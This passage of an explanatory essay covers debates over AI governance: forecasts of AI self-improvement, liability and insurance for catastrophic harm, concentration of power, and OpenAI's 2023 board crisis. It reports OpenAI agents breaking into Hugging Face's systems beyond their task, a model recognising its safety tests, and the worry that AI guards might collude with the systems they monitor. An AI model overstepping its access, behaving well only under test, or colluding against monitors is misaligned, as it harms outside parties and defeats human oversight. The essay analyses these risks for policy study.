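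They do support several rules for developers, including requirements to disclose information about models and report serious incidents, protection for employees who reveal dangers, audits, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models for safety. These rules all give the public and regulators information without giving anyone a veto over a release. They amount to a light form of special oversight that leaves the companies' leadership and ownership alone. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell adds that the essay's case against early AI safety laws doesn't apply to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

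The programme's greatest weakness is its dependence on capable government. Hardening hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this. In May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They think this is partly why politicians find restrictions tempting, since the president can impose them alone and the burden falls on unpopular companies. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking, but a government that fails to do so could end up without either restrictions or resilience.

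### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a reply in 2025 called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In it, Scott Alexander and his colleagues predict that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

They argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot on a phone, and in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Companies can be just as impatient. In July 2025, an update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people kept using it afterwards.

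Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that such figures count users without measuring what they do with AI. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. These numbers are now old, but the distinction between having access to a tool and reorganising work around it still matters.

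The reply is less effective against another part of the objection, the claim by Alexander and his colleagues that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the armed forces. A developer that uses its own model to do AI research doesn't have to persuade a hospital board or wait for a medical regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even a model which improved its own design would face bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials. The two sides disagree about whether a sufficiently capable system could get round these bottlenecks too. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), people who expect rapid diffusion think such systems would adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. The history of electrification can't settle this disagreement, because electricity was not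 a technology that could help with its own deployment.

Slow diffusion also offers little protection against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, and someone could accept their economic forecast but reject their view of safety.

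The next disagreement is about control and alignment. Aligning a model means training it to pursue the aims its developers intend. Controlling it means limiting the damage it could do, whatever its aims, for instance by monitoring its actions and giving it access only to the files it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think control can work without alignment, and write that it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early.

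Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is useful while AI is roughly as capable as people, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. They doubt it would hold against a system far more capable than its supervisors. They compare the problem to espionage, since an intelligence agency has to worry about whether its staff are loyal however good its computer security is. They add that if unaligned AI systems guard other unaligned AI systems, the guards may cooperate with the systems they are supposed to watch.

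Narayanan and Kapoor think power over the world matters more than intelligence, and that people working with AI tools, including weaker AI systems, will keep that power. They reject the idea of an AI that could overcome all human defences. But their argument assumes that organisations will withhold access from a system until it has been shown to be trustworthy. The break-in to Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI agents shows that a leading developer can get this wrong, though it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

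The third dispute concerns risks that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. Like Loi and colleagues, they distrust probabilities that are only personal judgements, and they add that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would first fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

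Alexander and his colleagues reply that this standard would rule out most preparation for the future. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, but a quarter of forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus put its chance before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor also want action on the risk that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how that might happen. In early 2020, some people dismissed the coronavirus because its spread beyond China was still an assumption, and by the time the evidence was conclusive, it was too late to prepare.

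The comparison with the pandemic is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show which preparations to choose. Stockpiling masks in January 2020 would have been cheap, and useful even if the virus had faded away, whereas closing every school would have been expensive and, in that case, useless. Kapoor and Narayanan later said that precaution is sometimes warranted, but needs a stronger justification when it restricts people and when less restrictive alternatives exist. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence a burdensome restriction requires. On either view, an unmeasured risk could justify building resilience.

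The two groups are closer on policy than on forecasts. Alexander and his colleagues describe their opponents as "maybe 75% allies" and share their support for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. They deny wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. They mainly favour company regulation and international treaties, which they think would reduce the concentration of power. But they doubt that spreading powerful AI widely makes society easier to protect, and point out that a government can enforce sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

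### The position in November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement little attention because they didn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. But they conceded in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself. They have since made the subject a priority. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher, founded a non-profit called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains the lab's outlook with a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks.

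People who take only AI's potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The authors put many AI chief executives in this quadrant, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they too think capabilities will decide everything. People in the opposite quadrant take only the bottlenecks seriously and want to fit AI into existing professions and institutions. The authors say too few people take both seriously, and they call this position the "missing quadrant".

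In medicine, for example, someone in the first group may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and someone in the second will answer that new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the second person is right about the obstacle but gives up too early. They want to know whether computer simulation could replace some tests, and how regulators would have to change to allow it. Bottlenecks depend partly on policy, and so the speed of change does too.

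They summarise their view in four theses. The first is that AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits. The second is that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one and resilience is the most neglected. The third thesis makes their position more demanding than a defence of existing law, because it requires agencies and professions to change before AI puts them under strain.

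Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still doubt that recursive self-improvement is close, because AI agents failed at open-ended research in their first tests, but they want early warning if that changes. The best evidence would be AI companies' internal data on how much research their models do and how much this speeds up the work. Rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not produce that information. People who expect slow change but want to know promptly if they are wrong therefore have a reason to support requiring AI developers to disclose more about their internal work than other companies do.

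## The view that AI will transform society within years, and why ordinary governance would then fail

Kapoor and his colleagues want early warning of recursive self-improvement because it is the development most likely to prove them wrong. Others believe it has already begun and expect AI to transform society within years. Many of them think the boards, courts and legislatures that restrain ordinary companies would then be too weak or too slow to restrain AI developers.

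### What the forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the best-known versions of this forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a person can, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few, though he acknowledged progress might be slower.

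Amodei then imagines a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million such geniuses will appear in about 2027. The adviser would have to ask whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment. He thinks the economy might grow by 10–20% a year, doubling every four to seven years. Moll and Imas doubt that such growth is near.

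In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced plans for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, as The Decoder reported. The intern would carry out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, while the researcher could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that it had met the first target and was making strong progress towards the second, but that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the 2028 date an "internal goal" that the company might miss, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

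Both companies benefit when investors believe such forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI, reached similar conclusions in *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and his co-authors included Eli Lifland, the top-ranked forecaster in a programme run by RAND, a US research institute. In their scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming in 2027, uses its AI to speed up research, and reaches superintelligence within months. In one of the two endings, the AI destroys humanity.

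The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the group now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* soon brought the dates forward. Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In its next update, the group estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*. Its dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so a slowdown imposed by a government would not prove the forecast wrong.

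### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research involves choosing an idea, writing code to test it, running the experiment and interpreting the result. If a model does some of this work well, its developer can finish the next model sooner, and that model can do more of the work and speed up development further. Amodei wrote in January that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that within one to two years one generation of AI might be able to build the next autonomously. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thought this feedback loop was "starting to happen" across the industry.

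The AI Futures Project estimates how long the first stage might take with a simple calculation based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the calculation tracks the excess above 1. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, assumes that the excess doubles every five months, and thinks the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If AI now makes engineers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, reaching 19 takes nearly nine doublings, or about three years and eight months. Even a large disagreement about present uplift therefore changes the date by only about two years, which matters less than the assumption that growth will remain exponential.

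Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Suppose programming takes up half of a research project and AI makes the programming 20 times as fast. The whole project still takes 52.5% of its original time, so research goes less than twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and thinks computing power may limit researchers more as other obstacles disappear. Rapid self-improvement therefore requires AI to take over nearly every step, including judging which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project has also added to its forecasts the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better method, which made a very sudden jump less likely.

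Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that the growth would be continuous, but argues that continuous growth can still be dangerously fast. The group also disputes the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from the slow progress of self-driving cars. It notes that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and argues that if AI learned as efficiently from experience, developers would need far fewer slow and risky trials.

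### Five ways in which ordinary governance could fail

The forecast alone doesn't show that ordinary rules would fail. There are five main reasons to think they would, and each depends on different assumptions.

| Reason for failure | Requires large effects? | Requires fast change? | Requires few firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on outsiders | No | No | No |
| Damages exceed what the company could pay | Yes, in the worst case | No | No |
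| Harm is irreversible | Yes, in the worst case | No | No |
| Legislation is slower than the technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| A few people gain unchecked power | Yes | No, but speed makes it harder to stop | Yes |

People who reject the forecast of rapid change can therefore still accept much of the argument against ordinary governance, because only the claim about legislation strictly depends on change being rapid.

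### Harm to people outside the company

The break-in at Hugging Face was a simple externality because OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no say in how OpenAI trained or contained them. The attack was unrelated to the task OpenAI had set them, and it did little financial damage. Amodei fears that, within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

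Customers can stop buying a product they dislike, but people who aren't customers have no such power over a developer. Competition can also discourage caution, because a developer that delays a model for more testing loses sales to its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never know that the delay protected them. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom and thinks that only legislation can fully stop it.

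Criminals may also use AI to harm outsiders. Amodei observes that the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to kill at random rarely occur in the same person, and he worries that AI will supply the skill to people who have the wish. Victims might sue the developer, but they would have to show that its model made a real difference, and the developer could blame the attacker.

Many other industries endanger outsiders, and governments deal with them through pollution limits, safety standards and lawsuits. A chemical company can poison a river without anyone proposing to change who appoints its board. Danger to outsiders is therefore only part of the case for special governance, which becomes stronger if the usual remedies stop working.

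### When damages exceed what the company could pay

A court can make a company pay only what it has. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages it owes. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $30,000 has no more to lose from causing $100,000 of damage than from causing $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, and then spend too little on running it safely, because others would bear most of the losses.

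Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a model that could cause $50 trillion of harm. Even if courts worked perfectly and took everything the company had, that would cover only 2% of the damage. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, the expected harm is $500 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is $10 billion. A safety programme that cost $20 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $250 billion of expected harm each year but save the company only $5 billion, so a company that considered only its own finances would reject it.

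Shavell's model puts this in general terms. Let x be the amount spent on safety, p(x) the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, H the harm and A the company's assets. In the simplest case, where the company pays for all the harm it can afford and is indifferent to risk as such, the two totals to minimise are:

Society: x + p(x) × H

Company: x + p(x) × A

The company stops spending when another dollar on safety would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. If H is 50 times A, that dollar would still prevent about $50 of expected harm. The gap depends on the ratio of possible harm to assets, so both very small companies and the richest in the world can be judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to start-ups that sell AI legal services. These start-ups can serve thousands of people at little cost, but a systematic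 error could harm many users at once and cause far more damage than the company could pay for.

In practice, victims might recover even less than 2%. Much of a developer's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could wipe these out before anyone collected damages. But the calculation omits other reasons executives have to be careful. They might lose their reputations, go to prison or die in the disaster. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security, although the damages it faced were trivial. The judgment-proof problem shows that liability is too weak an incentive, but companies also have other incentives to be careful.

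A company's incentive to be careful also depends on the liability rule. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful, because taking proper care frees it from liability altogether. If the safety programme in the example cost $8 billion, a company under strict liability would still reject it, since it would save only $5 billion. Under negligence, the company would spend the $8 billion to escape an expected loss of $10 billion. But a negligence rule requires courts to know what proper care is, which is difficult when developers don't know how to make the most advanced systems safe.

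### Insurance, punitive damages and other remedies

Compulsory insurance could restore part of the missing incentive. If an insurer charged the true expected cost, the company in the example would pay $500 billion a year. The $20 billion safety programme would then cut its premium by $250 billion, so the company would want to fund the programme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that premiums turn a possible future loss into regular payments that start now. The government has to require the insurance because a company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. The paper cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem and some evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

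The premium is hard to set because nobody has the accident records needed to tell whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.001%. At 1%, the company couldn't afford its $500 billion premium for long and would have to stop the dangerous work. That would be the right result if the estimate were correct and the benefits to everyone else did not exceed that amount. At 0.001%, the premium would be only $500 million.

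No private insurer could pay out $50 trillion either. Insurers rely on few customers having a disaster in the same year, but AI developers use similar training methods, which Amodei warns may fail in many systems at once.

Insurance can make a company less careful. Shavell's utility might stop training its staff properly once it was fully insured, because the insurer couldn't easily judge the training. In his model, if insurers can't observe care at all, compulsory full insurance leads companies to take none. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, confirmed that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to take care when insurers can observe it and weaken them when they can't. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need detailed knowledge of their internal tests, security and use of models. Getting it would require close to the access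 that supporters of embedded evaluators want, so insurance would be a poor substitute for oversight.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly and exclusively liable for certain severe accidents, up to a cap set by law. Developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap, which would be well above what they could be expected to pay themselves. A cap makes the risk easier to insure and keeps premiums affordable. But if the government capped liability at $2 trillion in the example, the company and its insurers would cover 4% of the harm and the public would bear the rest.

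The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using smaller accidents to make companies pay for the risk of larger ones. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes his plan, under which courts would award punitive damages for harms that are correlated with a disaster too large to insure. If one $50 trillion disaster could be expected for every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind, adding $50 billion to the damages for each accident would charge the company for the full risk of the disaster while it could still pay.

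*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Judges and juries would also have to estimate the correlation, so companies would get only a vague signal about what to fix. And the plan depends on small accidents happening first, so if a disaster came without warning, the company would have paid nothing towards it.

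The paper proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Governments already provide similar backing for nuclear operators and against terrorism. The fee could work even where compensation can't, because developers would pay it before any disaster and could reduce it by becoming safer. The paper concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against a risk to human existence, so in the worst case they would not face an insurer's usual financial pressure to set prices correctly.

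Shavell considers several other remedies. A government could require companies to own a minimum amount before they begin a dangerous activity, but this would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case, and no AI developer owns $50 trillion. It could extend liability to a parent company or to others who control the developer, which helps if they have money of their own. It could threaten executives with prison. Or it could set safety rules directly, which works regardless of the company's wealth but relies on regulators knowing what to require. Shavell thinks a combination would probably work best, because each remedy is imperfect.

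### Irreversible harm

Most ordinary governance corrects problems after they occur. Victims sue, shareholders replace directors, and voters replace governments. These remedies cannot revive people killed by an engineered virus or recall a dangerous model once people around the world have copied it. Political and economic changes may also be hard to reverse. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that very fast growth combined with very high inequality might become "potentially very hard to unstick".

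How much caution is justified depends partly on whether the harm can be reversed. For example, a new model might bring $100 billion of benefits in its first year but have a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of permanent harm, and a year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous. Waiting would cost $100 billion and avoid an expected loss of $500 billion, so testing first would be better. If people could repair the damage for $2 trillion, the expected loss would be only $20 billion, and releasing the model and correcting any mistake would be better.

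The calculation depends on tests finding the danger. Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass them all. Waiting also helps only when people can learn from it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models to understand today's risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models are capable enough for people to learn from them what can go wrong.

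Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, delaying it will mean that some patients die before a cure arrives. The argument for caution still holds, because humanity could not recover from extinction, whereas a delayed cure would still help later patients. But for harms short of a global catastrophe, delaying AI and proceeding with it may both do irreversible harm, so a government can't choose between them on irreversibility alone.

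### Laws that come too late

Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could barely program, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading developers. Congress can take several years to pass a law. If Kokotajlo's central estimates are right, a bill that took three years to pass would become law about 15 months after the automated coder arrived.

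Passing the law sooner may not help if nobody knows what it should contain. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. For this reason, Anthropic at first supported only laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models. The dilemma exists at any speed, but slow change leaves a long period in which the effects are visible and the technology is still manageable. Fast change might shorten that period to months.

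Rapid AI progress also strains a company's internal controls. Directors who meet every few months depend on managers to tell them what has happened in between. If a model began to improve its successors quickly, the people running the experiments might face the most important decisions before the board knew of those decisions. The public might know even less, because a developer can use a model for research without releasing it.

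Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Congress could also pass a law in advance that let an agency act once AI reached certain abilities, leaving the details until later. But everyone could see the pandemic, whereas a self-improving model inside a company might go unnoticed. Officials might also misuse a broad power granted in advance. The argument from speed therefore supports preparing institutions that can act quickly, but it doesn't show that they would act well.

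### Power that markets and voters can't check

Competition normally limits what a company can do to its customers, and elections limit what a government can do to its citizens. Amodei thinks powerful AI might weaken both. If each generation of AI helps build the next, the leading developer may pull further ahead and rivals may never catch up. Acemoglu worries about concentration even if progress is slow, so this danger doesn't depend entirely on speed. But competition authorities usually have years to build a case against a monopolist, and they would not have that time if a developer gained a decisive lead in months.

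Amodei also argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. Governments have to consider workers because they produce the nation's wealth, pay its taxes and can go on strike. If AI did most of the work, workers would keep their votes but lose much of their bargaining power. He finds it plausible that AI developers, chip makers and companies that build on AI could together earn about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion. The largest personal fortunes would then be well into the trillions. By comparison, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output in his day, which would be about $600 billion now.

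Force is a more direct route to power. A ruler who wants to seize power has to persuade enough soldiers and police to cooperate, and they can refuse an unlawful order. AI-controlled drones might obey whoever commanded them. In June, Amodei warned of a "surprise seizure of power" by a range of actors, including governments. He counts AI companies among the possible dangers because they control large data centres, have the greatest expertise in using their models and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people. They are unlikely to seize power openly because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, but he thinks they could still use their products to manipulate the public.

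Amodei describes ordinary corporate governance as "designed to protect shareholders and prevent ordinary abuses such as fraud". A board could therefore fulfil its duties to shareholders while the company acquired political influence that no private body should have. If a director objected, an owner with a majority of the votes could remove them.

This argument assumes that the most capable AI is concentrated in a few hands. If many companies and countries had models of similar strength, none could easily dominate the others, and such a balance looks possible as long as freely downloadable models remain only months behind the best. Amodei doubts that this would be enough, because several powerful governments might use AI to protect themselves from one another and still use it to repress their own citizens, who would have nothing comparable.

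### Why these failures don't determine a replacement

Each of these arguments compares ordinary governance with an ideal system that would account for every risk, act in time and never abuse its power. The practical alternatives are public agencies, mission-driven boards, state ownership and international bodies, which have faults of their own. A government that owned an AI developer couldn't pay for a $50 trillion disaster either, and its ministers might want to use the technology to strengthen the army or win the next election. Amodei's list of those who might seize power includes democratic governments, so moving control from a company to the state could reduce the risk that the company seizes power but increase the risk that the government does.

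A remedy for one failure may also make another worse. Splitting a $1 trillion developer into ten companies worth $100 billion each would make it harder for any of them to dominate a government. But if each could still cause $50 trillion of harm, the most it could lose is its own value, which is 0.2% of that harm, down from 2% before the split. Each would also have more rivals to race against. Similarly, an agency that could stop a dangerous training run overnight would solve the problem of slow legislation, but it could also use that power to favour one company or punish another before a court could intervene.

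People who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He proposes slowing development without stopping it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

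Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who also fears recursive self-improvement, considers Amodei's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85, when the car should stop. Amodei replies to such demands that authoritarian governments would keep going if democratic countries stopped. Both men believe superintelligence is near, but that doesn't settle their disagreement about what rivals would do, whether anyone could enforce a halt, and how much a short delay would improve safety.

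## Whether the people who run AI companies should meet a higher standard

Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic keeps Amodei's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. AI safety depends heavily on statements like this. One response is to hold AI executives to a higher standard, by vetting them and making them easier to dismiss than the heads of ordinary companies. Another is to write rules that would work even if the executives were dishonest. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where the board dismissed Sam Altman for a lack of candour in November 2023 but he returned within five days.

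### Why character might matter more as the stakes rise

A law can require a developer to report serious incidents, but someone at the company has to decide which incidents are serious, and whether a worrying test result is real or a fault in the test. In most industries, outsiders eventually learn whether such decisions were honest. Engineers can examine a bridge, and doctors can count a drug's side effects. But a developer's internal use of a model may stay hidden, and if AI improves quickly, a false reassurance could go uncorrected for as long as it mattered.

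After leaving OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said that accountability is paramount for technology this "potentially world-changing", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024). In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman alone to decide whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack.

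People who regard AI as an ordinary product can reply that shareholders and the general law on fraud and faulty products should deal with an untrustworthy chief executive, as they do at other software companies, whose heads do not need a state licence.

A different objection, which applies even if the stakes are enormous, is that virtue is hard to detect in advance and may not survive gaining power, so no governance design should depend on it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, came close to this view in sworn testimony in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He expected that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get the job. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) adds that the industry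 would require the same scale and speed whoever led it.

These objections weaken the case for trying to select good people. They do much less to weaken the case for making leaders removable, because voters who can remove a bad president don't need an exceptionally virtuous one.

### The founders' quarrel over control in 2017

OpenAI's founders had this argument among themselves six years before the dismissal. Altman, Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they began to negotiate over a company that could raise the money. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk proposed that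 he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that this would change quickly.

Musk wanted the right to appoint four of the first seven directors, with the other three seats going to the other founders. The board would then grow to perhaps 16 members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. But each new director would need approval from all but one of the existing directors, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked the expansion that would dilute his control.

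On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had persuaded them that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep it as the company made progress. All of them already worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman's argument, which holds whatever one thinks of Musk's character, was that it made no sense to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, when they could build one that prevented this.

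In the same letter, the writers questioned Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive had kept changing. They also admitted that they had not challenged Musk over control earlier because they were thinking about their financial return two or three years ahead, and their own shares seemed good enough.

Musk ended the discussions that day, and he left OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI published the emails to defend itself against his later lawsuit, so the selection favours OpenAI, though Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the September letter from the court record. Musk's lawyers preferred to cite Brockman's private notes from that November, in which he wrote that converting the non-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that Musk could correctly say the others hadn't been honest with him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) responds that Brockman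 was worrying about accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them, and that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted those terms.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and would leave. Four directors made the decision: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive of Quora). The last three were independent and held no shares (OpenAI, 2023), so in principle they were ideally placed to put the mission first.

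Toner explained the decision the following May. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening in the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. ChatGPT posed little threat to humanity, so the launch may have been consistent with Altman's 2015 plan. But a board can't judge whether a product needs its consent if it doesn't know the product exists.

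Much of the written case against Altman came from Sutskever, who testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman.

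His testimony also shows that the investigation was thin. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever didn't check her accounts with the other people involved. In one section, he accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's view of a safety review for the model GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never spoke to the colleague, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

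The board that replaced these directors had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, it found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion. But it also found that the directors hadn't made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision, the firm concluded, which casts doubt on the popular story that cautious directors sacked a reckless executive. They dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, which would be a reason to dismiss the head of any company.

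### Why Altman returned

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling on the whole board to resign and reinstate Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs if they left, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no advance notice of Altman's removal. He recalls in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* that the directors couldn't give him clear answers about their decision. He offered to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to stop them joining or starting a rival.

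Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, nearly three times its $29 billion valuation in April. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman came back. Soon after he did, GZERO Media reported that the sale would proceed.

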